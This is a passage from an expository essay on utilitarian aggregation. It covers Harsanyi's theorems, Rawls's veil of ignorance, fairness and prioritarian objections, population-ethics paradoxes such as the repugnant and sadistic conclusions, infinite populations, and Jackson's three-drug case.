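Moving from the low level to the high one therefore counts the same for everyone, and we can use one utility scale for all. To apply this principle, we have to compare levels of welfare and know when Ben is exactly as well off as Ana. Utilitarians generally need to compare only gains and losses. Here, comparing levels is enough because the theorem has already used gambles to measure the gaps between them. Relative utilitarians instead get equal weights by stipulating that the gap between best and worst outcomes is the same size for everyone.

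Harsanyi thought the theorem had some force even for people who doubt that welfare can be compared between people. He compared it to decision theory, in which a rational person acts as if she assigned probabilities to events, even when she lacks the information to do so objectively. Someone who accepts his premises likewise has to act as if she could compare people's welfare. This may show that she should use some set of weights, but it doesn't help her choose them.

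### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953, now known as the Impartial Observer Theorem. He imagined someone who ranks social arrangements as she would if she had an equal chance of being each person in them, with that person's tastes and other traits. Her preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. When she imagines being Ana for certain, she prefers whatever is better for Ana, and likewise for everyone else. Her expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities, expressed on her scale. With a fixed population, ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the total.

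In the ferry case, sailing gives Ana an expected welfare of 8.6 and Ben and Chloe 2.8 each, an average of about 4.7. Waiting gives them 1, 4 and 4, an average of 3. If welfare and utility coincide, an observer who might turn out to be any of the three would want Chloe to sail.

John Rawls made this kind of choice famous as the "veil of ignorance", but his choosers cannot use probabilities. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule and pick the arrangement in which the worst-off are as well off as possible. In the earlier example, option X gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, and option Y gives Ana 4 and Ben 5. Harsanyi's observer expects 5 from X and 4.5 from Y, so she chooses X. Rawls's chooser picks Y, because its worst-off person gets 4 rather than 0.

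Rawls objected that someone who knows nothing about who she will be has no basis for treating every possibility as equally likely. But Harsanyi gives his observer equal chances in order to count everyone equally, not because he infers them from her ignorance. Without probabilities, it is also unclear why she should choose by maximin. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, suggests that on a standard theory of rational choice, a person in complete uncertainty would leave many options unranked. Maximin would then be at best one permissible way to choose, whereas Rawls needs it to be the only one. Maximin is also extreme, since it would forbid letting a thousand people have 100 each if that reduced one person from 4 to 3.9.

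McCarthy thinks that many of Rawls's informal remarks fit better with rejecting the continuity axiom. Some lives, such as one of long enslavement, may be so bad that no small improvement is worth any risk of living them. Continuity implies that a small enough risk is always worth taking, and McCarthy allows that reasonable people can disagree about this. But someone who rejects continuity only for such catastrophes has no reason to use maximin when the worst-off will have 3.9 or 4.

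More generally, the veil adds little to the Aggregation Theorem. A rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone already satisfies Harsanyi's other premises, so anyone who doubts those premises has the same reason to doubt the thought experiment. The thought experiment also excludes some impartial views. The observer cares only about how her own life will go, so she gives no weight to equality as such. Someone who cares about equality for everyone's sake might reasonably refuse to choose as she does.

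### Fair chances and equal results

McCarthy combines examples from the economists Peter Diamond and Roger Myerson that show where concern for fairness and equality conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Each entry gives Ana's welfare and then Ben's:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Fair toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ana for certain | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

All three have an expected total of 1, so the expected-welfare definition ranks them equally.

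Diamond objected in 1967 that the fair toss seems better than giving the good to Ana for certain, because it gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's premises rule this out. Impartiality implies that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. The independence axiom then lets us replace one with the other on tails without making the gamble better or worse, which turns the bottom row into the middle one. Diamond therefore rejected independence for the overall ranking, although he could accept it for each person's own ranking.

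The fair toss may appeal to people partly because of its effects on welfare. Without it, Ben may resent being passed over, or people may come to distrust whoever hands things out. If so, the numbers in the table are wrong, and the definition can favour the toss once we correct them. But many people would still prefer the toss even if Ben never found out.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that once the coin lands on heads, Ana has 1 and Ben has 0, exactly as if Chloe had favoured Ana from the start. If a toss is better than simply giving the good to Ana, why not toss again? The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance. But this implies that losing a fair toss differs morally from never having had a chance, even when everyone's welfare is the same. That is a reason to deny that only welfare matters in outcomes, and someone who denies this can keep the independence axiom. The objection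 still counts against the expected-welfare definition, which treats the toss as permissible but no better than favouritism, and as worse if tossing the coin reduces expected welfare at all.

Myerson's example concerns equality after the event. Ana and Ben are certain to end up equal in "same fate" and unequal in the fair toss. An egalitarian, who thinks that equality is good in itself, therefore prefers "same fate". But both gambles give each person an even chance of 1 or 0, so the Pareto principle ranks the gambles equally. This is the comparison the proof used to establish addition, with a and b set to 1. An egalitarian who rejects the equal ranking therefore rejects the step that makes overall value a sum.

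Utilitarians reply by asking whom the equality benefits. Suppose we reduce the chance of heads in "same fate" to 49 per cent. An egalitarian who cares more than a little about equality would still prefer "same fate" to the fair toss, although it now gives both Ana and Ben a worse prospect. If Ana and Ben would choose the fair toss, it is hard to see for whose sake the egalitarian is overruling them.

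An egalitarian can reply with a similar example. Suppose the alternative to the fair toss is to give both people 0.49 for certain. Each expects 0.5 from the toss, so the Pareto principle favours it. Yet the egalitarian knows in advance that, however the coin lands, she will wish that both had received 0.49. She can argue that not knowing who will win gives her no reason to choose differently now. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whom Greaves cites, argue against ex ante Pareto in "Decide as you would with full information!" A utilitarian has no such regret, since the total is 1 after the toss and 0.98 otherwise. The conflict arises only for people who already value equality, so the example may not persuade anyone else, but it shows that the Pareto principle is less neutral than it first appears.

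McCarthy describes a narrower version of the principle that egalitarians can keep. It applies only when the two gambles are also comparable in how equal their results are. Egalitarians who accept it can agree with Harsanyi in most cases where everyone gains, but they no longer have to add welfare up.

### Agreement based on different beliefs

The Pareto principle looks most attractive as a way of respecting unanimity, but people can agree on a gamble because they disagree about the facts. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure that the morning fog will clear early, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will last until noon. They consider a bet on this that would raise the winner's welfare by 4 and lower the loser's by 6. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3. If we apply the Pareto principle to their own beliefs, the bet is an improvement, even though it is certain to lower their total welfare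 by 2.

McCarthy calls this an apparent pathology of the principle, because the principle can favour a gamble that is sure to have a worse result. Greaves reports a related argument from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about the world deserve less deference.

The usual remedy is to judge everyone's prospects with a single set of probabilities. If Chloe thinks the two kinds of morning are equally likely, Ana and Ben each have an expected loss of 1, and the Pareto principle counts against the bet. The expected-welfare definition already works this way, since P(w | a) comes from what the acting agent can work out. But following the principle would no longer mean respecting what people actually agree to, because Chloe could overrule a unanimous choice if she thinks everyone has misjudged the odds. Someone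 who sees ethics mainly as a fair compromise between people with different beliefs might prefer to keep the original principle and accept the pathology.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's welfare. If Ana and Ben each have a welfare of 5, the total is about 4.5, while if Ana has 10 and Ben has 0, it is about 3.2. Derek Parfit, who named this view, presented it as an alternative to egalitarianism. Egalitarians think that making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even if it helps nobody. Prioritarians see nothing good in this, because they think a person's claim to priority depends on how badly off she is in absolute terms.

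This difference is easiest to see when Ana is the only person in the world. Suppose that a welfare level of 1 for certain and an even chance of 2 or 0 are equally good for her. By the Pareto principle, they are equally good overall. McCarthy argues that a prioritarian should rank the certain outcome higher, because changes in welfare matter more when Ana is badly off, so the possible loss should count for more than the equal possible gain.

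The priority view, which Parfit defended, implies that if only Ana existed, an option could be better overall without being better for her. Some philosophers find this absurd, while others accept it. McCarthy instead objects that the view is needlessly complicated. When there is no uncertainty, prioritarian premises and Harsanyi's allow the same rankings of distributions. For example, suppose an even chance of 10 or 0 is worse for someone than 5 for certain. Harsanyi's premises then favour giving Ana and Ben 5 each over giving one 10 and the other 0, without any special priority for the worse off.

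This reply works only if the utilities Harsanyi adds up can differ from the original welfare numbers. But if they can, his theorem no longer obviously supports utilitarianism.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi proved that overall value is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, and the proof doesn't show that welfare and VNM utility are the same quantity. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised this problem in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark later developed it.

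Suppose a person's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare. A welfare of 4 then has a utility of 2, and an even chance of 16 or 0 also has an expected utility of 2, so the two are equally good for her. The sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities is 4 if each has a welfare of 4, and also if Ana has 16 and Ben has 0. By Harsanyi's theorem, these two outcomes are equally good, although total welfare is 8 in the first and 16 in the second. With these utilities, his premises lead to a prioritarian ranking.

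The theorem therefore links how cautious we should be in taking risks with one person's welfare to how much we should mind an unequal distribution between several people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the theorem yields utilitarianism if caution is never appropriate, meaning that an even chance of doubling someone's welfare or losing all of it is exactly as good for her as keeping what she has. Any degree of caution yields a matching degree of priority for the worse off.

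To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needs the claim that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it has higher expected welfare. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. It looks doubtful, since few people would stake everything good in their lives on a coin toss, even at slightly favourable odds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence: given impartiality, everyone must share the same utility function and so the same attitude to risk, and if there has to be a single correct attitude, neutrality is the least arbitrary. This defence does not seem decisive, because someone who finds it incredible that everyone should have the same attitude to risk could take that as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

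Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether the objection has a definite meaning. She imagines a team storing cubic packages of different sizes, who can all tell which of two packages is bigger. But if someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, the question has no answer until he says whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves suggests that "welfare" was similarly imprecise before modern decision theory. People could say which lives were better, and they talked about large and small improvements, but their usage didn't settle exactly when one improvement was twice as large as another.

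On this view, Harsanyi was proposing VNM utility as a precise meaning for the unclear word "welfare", not confusing the two. He then showed that overall value is a weighted sum of welfare in this sense. Sen and Weymark's question of whether VNM utility is really welfare would be about what the word means. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

Her argument holds only if no better scale is available. Ng and Edgeworth offered one by counting the smallest differences in happiness that a person can notice. McCarthy gives an example that counts against a simple version of this method. A wine connoisseur can tell hundreds of wines apart. One gamble gives her an even chance of the best wine or a rough house wine. Another gives her an even chance of the second-best wine or a wine one step above the house wine. Counting steps makes these gambles equal, but she may reasonably prefer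 the first, because tasting the best wine matters a lot to her and a slightly better house wine hardly matters. Greaves likewise argues that VNM utility has an advantage here, since it comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking and so reflects how much each change matters.

Greaves presents her conclusion about the meaning of "welfare" as tentative, and concedes that the critics would be right if the word already referred to a different scale. This matters most for hedonists, because if pleasure has a natural unit, perhaps in the firing of certain neurons, Harsanyi's theorem does not settle whether overall value is the sum of those units. Someone with no such unit in mind can reasonably adopt his definition. But then the claim that we should add up welfare is partly a decision about how to measure it, and so is weaker than it sounds.

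McCarthy thinks the name matters little. If the premises are true, then once we know which gambles are better for each person, we also know which are better overall. But we may be less sure about gambles than about distributions. Chloe might not know whether an even chance of 10 or 0 is better for Ana than 4 for certain, yet feel confident that it is better for Ana and Ben to have 4 each than for one to have 10 and the other 0. McCarthy sees nothing wrong with reasoning from the distribution to the gamble, but anyone who does so relies on moral judgments that the theorem was supposed to support.

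### How far the premises can be weakened

Harsanyi also endorsed a theorem, first proved by Marcus Fleming in 1952, that derives a sum without using gambles. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. We can take a small gain for Ana as our unit and divide what Ben has into steps that each matter morally as much as that gain, then do the same for a third person. By separability, a step keeps its value whatever the others have, so we can move steps from one person to another without making things better or worse. To compare any two outcomes, we move all the steps to one person and count them.

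This method defines a step by its moral importance, so a prioritarian can accept it and say that a step contains less welfare when the person is badly off. The method also gives no reason to rank acts by expected value.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, went in the other direction. They kept the gambles but dropped completeness, continuity and independence, both for individuals and for the overall ranking. They assumed that a single ranking describes how good any set of chances is for any person, and replaced Harsanyi's premises with these:

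- If each person has the same chances of the same levels of welfare in two gambles, the gambles are equally good overall.
- If two gambles each give everyone the same chances and guarantee that all will end up equal, the overall ranking of those gambles matches the ranking for each person.
- Making people change places in one part of a gamble does not make the whole gamble better or worse.

From these premises, McCarthy and colleagues proved that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when it would be at least as good for a person with an equal chance of being anyone in it. If we randomly shuffle people's places in any gamble, its value stays the same by the last premise. Everyone now has the same chances, which are the average of the chances people had before. We can therefore use the other premises to rank the gamble by how good those average chances are for one person.

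If the ranking for individuals obeys expected utility theory, this rule leads back to Harsanyi's sum. If it doesn't, the result can look very different. McCarthy and colleagues consider people who weight outcomes cautiously, by squaring the probability of doing at least as well as a given level. In a population of four, the rule gives these scores:

| Distribution | Total welfare | Score |
|---|---|---|
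| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 7 | 0.8125 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.25 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.3125 |

Under this rule, moving the first two people from (1, 1) to (5, 0) makes things worse if everyone else has 1 and better if everyone else has 0. This violates separability and has the same pattern as the choices Allais described. With a still more cautious weighting, the rule becomes Rawls's maximin.

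The step from gambles to a sum therefore depends heavily on independence. However, dropping independence does not help Diamond or Myerson. In all three of their gambles, a person with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben has an even chance of 1 or 0, so this rule still ranks the gambles equally. Independence is also hard to avoid. McCarthy and colleagues show that a suitably strong Pareto principle brings back nearly all of it, together with a form of expected total utility.

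Other recent work keeps independence but drops completeness, so that people can be undecided between two gambles. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) represent each person by a set of utility functions, and the person ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. Suppose Ana thinks policy A is better than policy B, and Ben cannot decide. The ordinary Pareto principle does not apply here. Kurata and Nakamura add the principle that society should not rank B at least as high as A, because neither Ana nor Ben does.

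They prove that, if there is some pair of outcomes that every function ranks the same way, this principle limits which sets society can have. For any choice of one function from each person's set, society's set must contain some weighted sum of the chosen functions. Society therefore cannot ignore any combination of views that people find plausible. This conclusion is weaker than utilitarianism because the weights can differ from one combination to another, and some can be zero. If everyone has the same set of functions, though, the new principle and the ordinary one together require society to have that set too.

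Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers someone who accepts the Pareto principle only approximately. The person's overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, and if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the person scores the first at most ε below the second. Nascimento proves that the person's scores are then within ε/2 of some weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

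This limits how far a moderate egalitarian can move away from adding. Suppose she gives an outcome a score of 2 if Ana and Ben both have 1, 0 if neither does, and only 0.8 if exactly one does. She then scores "same fate" at 1 and the fair toss at 0.8, so she violates the Pareto principle by 0.2. Adding Ana's and Ben's utilities and subtracting 0.1 gives 1.9, −0.1 and 0.9, each within 0.1 of her score. To move much further from a sum, she would have to be willing to reject options that are better for everyone by a larger margin.

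## Which beings and which future people count

Harsanyi's theorem starts with a fixed set of people, who so far have been Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose the ferry also carries Ana's baby and sixty hens in crates. The baby and the hens can't think about whether to sail, but a rough sea could harm them.

A moral patient is a being whose welfare counts morally, whether or not it can act or reason. Chloe is both the agent and a moral patient, while the baby is only a patient. Defining morality by the welfare of "affected agents" therefore either leaves out the baby and the hens or uses "agent" loosely to mean anything that can fare well or badly.

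### Sentience, preference and agency

On a sentience test, a being counts if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Bentham proposed something like this test in a footnote to his *Introduction*, where he asked whether animals can suffer rather than whether they can reason or talk. On a preference test, a being counts if it wants things. On an agency test, it counts only if it can act for reasons or, in stricter versions, make moral judgments.

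The agency test suits people who see morality as a set of terms that agents could agree on, but it fits badly with the expected-welfare definition. If only welfare matters in outcomes, a baby's pain is a loss whether or not the baby can reason. The definition also doesn't need a separate test of standing, because anything that has welfare goes into the sum. Hedonists will therefore count sentient beings, and desire theorists will count beings that have preferences.

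Sentience and preference usually go together in animals, since a creature in pain normally wants the pain to stop. But some things pursue goals without feeling anything. A thermostat, for example, steers a room towards 20 degrees, and a desire theorist has to either explain why this isn't a preference or give it some weight.

It can also be unclear whether a particular creature passes a test, but Chloe can treat this like any other uncertainty. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that hens can suffer, and that if they can, a rough crossing would reduce each hen's welfare by 2 units. The expected loss in a rough crossing is then 1 unit per hen, or 60 in all. With a 10 per cent chance of rough water, this lowers the expected total for sailing by 6, from 14.2 to 8.2. If waiting doesn't harm the hens, the total for waiting is still 9, so Chloe should stay in port.

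### Finding the patients in a physical world

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, allowed that even very simple systems might count in the utilitarian sum. Earlier formal versions of utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's, start from a list of agents with known utility functions. A purely physical description of the world contains no such list, so Oesterheld asked how to work out from it which beings count and what they prefer.

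His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as black or white. The cells change state at each time step according to a fixed rule. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one moment. If the world contained a cat, the cat would be a structure, and so would half the cat, or its left ear plus a patch of carpet. A history, h, is the whole sequence of states the world goes through.

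For each structure, Oesterheld considers every possible utility function u that gives a number to each history. He then uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to infer how likely it is that u is the structure's goal:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the fact that this structure exists at this moment. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler goals. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities of all possible goals add up to 1.

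Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only two possible goals are keeping a region warm, with a prior probability of 0.1, and indifference, which gives every history the same score, with a prior of 0.9. A chooser who wanted warmth would pick a heater-like structure with probability 0.2, and an indifferent chooser would pick it with probability 0.01. The probability that this structure "wants" warmth is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or about 0.69. If both choosers would pick a random blotch with probability 0.01, the probability that the blotch "wants" warmth stays at 0.1.

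A structure's welfare is then the average of u(h) over all possible goals, weighted by these probabilities. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step t:

Σ_t Σ_s Σ_u P(u | s) × u(h)

This formula does not explicitly exclude rocks. But if a rock is almost certainly indifferent, its welfare is nearly the same in every history and hardly affects which history is best. Moral standing becomes a matter of degree, and Oesterheld avoids the seemingly very hard task of defining "alive", "person" or "conscious" in physical terms.

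Oesterheld has to assume that feelings count only so far as they show up as goals, which a hedonist would reject. He also sets aside the problem of finding a common unit for different beings' welfare. P(s | u) depends on what a rational agent would choose, and decision theorists still dispute that.

Nobody can compute the result, even for a simulated world. Oesterheld's suggested prior is incomputable, so no program could calculate it exactly. The sum runs over all structures, goals and time steps, and it can be infinite or depend on the order in which the terms are added. Applying it to our universe would also require complete information about every particle.

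This makes the proposal hard to assess as ethics, because nobody can check whether its results are sensible. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total. The blotch's 0.1 is small, but there may be vastly more blotches than cats. The formula also counts Ana an enormous number of times, because Ana and Ana minus one hair are different structures with almost the same goals. It may count a larger person even more often.

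### Acts that decide who will exist

Even a complete list of the beings whose welfare counts wouldn't tell us how to total their welfare, because an act can change who exists. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't solve this problem because, in McCarthy's formulation, one gamble can be better for a person than another only if she exists in every possible outcome of both.

Suppose Ana wants a child. If she conceives now, while she is taking a certain medicine, the child will have a welfare of 30 on a scale where 100 is an excellent life. If she waits three months, her child will have a welfare of 60. Waiting seems better, but it isn't better for the child she would conceive now. That child would have a life worth living and would never exist if she waited, because a different egg and sperm would meet and produce someone else.

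Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's version, in which a community uses up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, after which the quality of life is much lower. But conservation would have changed who met whom and when they conceived, so the people who live after the decline would almost certainly never have existed. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

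If their lives are worth living, depletion is not worse for any of them. So depletion is not wrong if we accept the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit stated as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of this intuition, writing that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

A few philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. Others argue that one can harm a person without making her worse off, or that the wrong lies in the agent's attitudes. A reply based on probability is more relevant to the expected-welfare definition. Before the community chooses, any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist under either policy. If depletion doesn't make her existence any likelier, conservation gives her a better prospect, because her life would be better if she existed. This reply doesn't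 help if a couple must choose between two embryos, one of which carries a painful illness, because each possible child would exist under only one option.

Many consequentialists instead give up the person-affecting intuition and compare total welfare, regardless of who would exist. On this view, Ana should wait, because 60 is more than 30.

### Four rules for different numbers of people

Comparing total welfare is less comfortable when the number of people also changes. Suppose we can have either 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 or 1 trillion people with a welfare of 1, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The second option has the larger total. Under a critical-level rule, we subtract a fixed amount, here 10, from each person's welfare before adding. Under a person-affecting rule, we check whether either option is worse for anyone who would exist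 under it.

| Rule | 10 billion at 80 | 1 trillion at 1 | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | The trillion |
| Average | 80 | 1 | The 10 billion |
| Critical level of 10 | 700 billion | −9,000 billion | The 10 billion |
| Person-affecting, if the 10 billion are also among the trillion | They have 80 | They have 1 | The 10 billion |
| Person-affecting, if nobody is in both groups | Worse for nobody | Worse for nobody | Neither |

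Under the total rule, however large and happy a population is, some much larger population ranks above it even though every life in the larger one is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. How large the second population must be depends heavily on where we set the neutral level. If we have set it too low by just 0.25, the totals become 797.5 billion and 750 billion, and the smaller population ranks higher. But a still larger population at the same low level of welfare would rank above it.

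*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) describes a worse case, the very repugnant conclusion. A world with 10 billion people in torment at −80 and 2 trillion people at 1 has a total welfare of 1,200 billion. The total rule therefore ranks it above the world with 10 billion people at 80 and no suffering, which has a total of 800 billion.

The average rule avoids both conclusions but has strange implications for adding people. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, starts with ten people at welfare level 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. Under the average rule, it is therefore better to create the one person whose life is worse than nothing, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. In Parfit's more extreme example, everyone is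 in agony at −80, and creating more people in agony at −79 counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

Critical-level rules lead to the sadistic conclusion too. With a critical level of 10, a trillion people at 9 score −1,000 billion, and 10 billion people at −80 score −900 billion. The rule ranks the tormented population higher, although everyone in the larger one has a life worth living. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name "sadistic" unfair, since people who hold this view would regret the existence of those who suffer, but he couldn't see how the view could be true. The critical level also only moves the original problem to lives just above that level. A trillion people at 11 score 1,000 billion, which again beats 10 billion people at 80, who score 700 billion.

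A person-affecting rule does worst when nobody exists in both outcomes. It gives us no reason to prefer 10 billion people at a welfare level of 80 to a different 10 billion people at a level of 1, because neither outcome is worse for anyone in it.

Ng proposed a compromise that multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population increases. In one version, the first person adds 1 to this number, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on. The number can never exceed 10, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. But *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) points out that the sadistic conclusion returns. If one person exists with welfare 100, adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

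### Why no rule avoids every bad result

The repugnant conclusion is harder to reject because there is a short argument for it. Imagine a population of 10 billion people, each at a welfare level of 80. Another 990 billion people at 0.2 are then added without affecting anyone else. Their lives are worth living, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. The total is now 998 billion. If everyone were then moved to exactly 1, the total would rise to 1,000 billion and the inequality would disappear, which seems better. If neither step is a mistake, and "better than" is transitive, a population of a trillion people at 1 is better than one of 10 billion at 80.

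Many philosophers reject the first step, because they doubt that adding people with such poor lives is harmless. Arrhenius showed that rejecting it isn't enough. He proved that no ranking of all possible populations, based only on welfare, meets these six conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
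- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person with a life slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
- The ranking does not imply the repugnant conclusion.
- The ranking does not imply the sadistic conclusion.
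- An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

The total rule implies the repugnant conclusion, and the average and critical-level rules imply the sadistic conclusion. Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, fails the third condition because it lets one slightly bad life outweigh any number of excellent ones.

Sakamoto constructs a rule that avoids both named conclusions and still favours transfers from rich to poor and gains that harm nobody. It adds two scores. The first rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The second is a kind of geometric mean, which multiplies people's welfare together and drops to zero if anyone is at or below zero. If the first score runs from 0 to 1, ten people at 80 have a combined score between 80 and 81. Adding one person at 0 cuts it to 1 or less. This also violates Arrhenius's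 third condition, and it seems too much to accept, since the extra person's life isn't even bad.

Another response is that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Arrhenius's proof assumes that we can rank every pair. He doubts that this response works for someone who thinks only welfare matters, because if we can compare people's welfare, it is unclear why we couldn't compare very happy populations with barely happy ones. The entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) mentions a further possibility, that some excellent lives contain more welfare than any number of lives barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight kinds of response, including accepting the conclusion.

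In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that a theory should not be ruled out just because it implies the repugnant conclusion. They don't jointly endorse the conclusion, and their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition against it because people find very large numbers hard to grasp, may imagine themselves living in one of the populations and so favour the happier one, and may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life. Others note that we already let many small benefits outweigh a few large ones when the population is fixed. Parfit himself wrote late in his career that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

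These are good reasons not to treat the repugnant conclusion as a refutation. They help less with the very repugnant conclusion, which includes lives that really are terrible. Arrhenius proved a later theorem which requires that adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of horrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. The total rule fails this condition. The theorem doesn't forbid the repugnant conclusion outright or assume that we can rank every pair of populations, but it does assume that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone who thinks excellent lives outrank any number of barely good ones can deny that assumption.

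Anyone who simply adds up welfare must therefore accept both conclusions. Accepting them is easier for someone who already believes that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death.

### Infinite populations

The total rule ranks all finite populations. But Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that some mainstream cosmological theories suggest an infinite universe with infinitely many inhabited planets. If infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 or more and nobody is below zero, the total is infinite whether Chloe sails or waits. If there are also infinitely many people with a welfare of −1 or less, there may be no total, because the sum can depend on the order of addition.

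One repair is to compare two outcomes person by person. We subtract each person's welfare in the second outcome from her welfare in the first, then add up the differences. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) study a rule on which the first outcome is at least as good if the differences add up to zero or more, or to positive infinity, in whatever order we add them. If Chloe's choice affects only three people, everyone else's difference is zero, so only those three affect the comparison.

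The drawback is that we can't rank some outcomes. Suppose infinitely many people live in the east and infinitely many in the west. In one outcome, every easterner has welfare 1 and every westerner has welfare 0. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Each person's welfare differs between the outcomes by +1 or −1, and these infinitely many differences have no total that is independent of the order in which we add them.

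Suppose these outcomes are equally good, and one easterner then drops from 1 to 0 in the first. This is worse for her and better for nobody, so the first outcome should now be worse than the second. But infinitely many easterners are still at 1, and we can pair them off with the westerners. If each pair swaps places, each outcome turns into the other. An impartial ranking would then have to rank each outcome below the other, which is impossible.

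Goodman and Lederman show that a more sophisticated rule of this kind would not remove the gaps. They consider outcomes with finitely many different welfare levels. Their result applies to any ranking that is impartial, places an outcome higher when someone gains and nobody is harmed, and meets a further condition on mixing outcomes. No such ranking can compare a pair of outcomes that the person-by-person rule leaves unranked.

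Ord's own proposal uses infinite numbers of different sizes, so that 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly twice 1 + 1 + 1 + …. But to add up welfare across space, he has to start from a central point and work outwards, and physicists generally think the universe has no centre.

Average utilitarians face these problems too. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) concludes that average utilitarians who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world should use a critical-level rule, with the critical level set at the average welfare of everyone else. They then face the sadistic conclusion again, in its critical-level form.

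The person-by-person repair may also fail for ordinary choices. If Chloe's crossing changes when people meet and conceive, and if there will always be new generations, then infinitely many people might exist only if she sails and infinitely many others only if she waits. If we count non-existence as 0 and all these people have a welfare of at least 1, the gains and losses from sailing rather than waiting both add up to infinity, so the rule can't rank the two choices.

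## Whose beliefs settle what is right

The probabilities in the expected-welfare formula come from what the agent can work out, and that phrase is ambiguous. For Chloe, it could mean the chance she actually assigns to a rough crossing, or the chance that the forecast and her other evidence support. Someone could also object that neither matters, only whether the sea will in fact be rough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three corresponding senses of "ought":

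- In the fact-relative or objective sense, what you ought to do depends on how things really are, whether or not you know it.
- In the belief-relative or subjective sense, it depends on your credences, which are your degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.
- In the evidence-relative or prospective sense, it depends on how likely things are on your evidence, even if your credences don't match it.

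Some philosophers think that "ought" has only one of these senses and disagree about which. Others accept two or more. The expected-welfare definition must rely on only one sense, because it sets a single standard for whether an act is right.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard test case in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

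| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

In the fact-relative sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. In the other two senses, she ought to prescribe A, the one drug she knows is not the best. We would blame her for prescribing B, even if it turned out to be the cure, but not for prescribing A.

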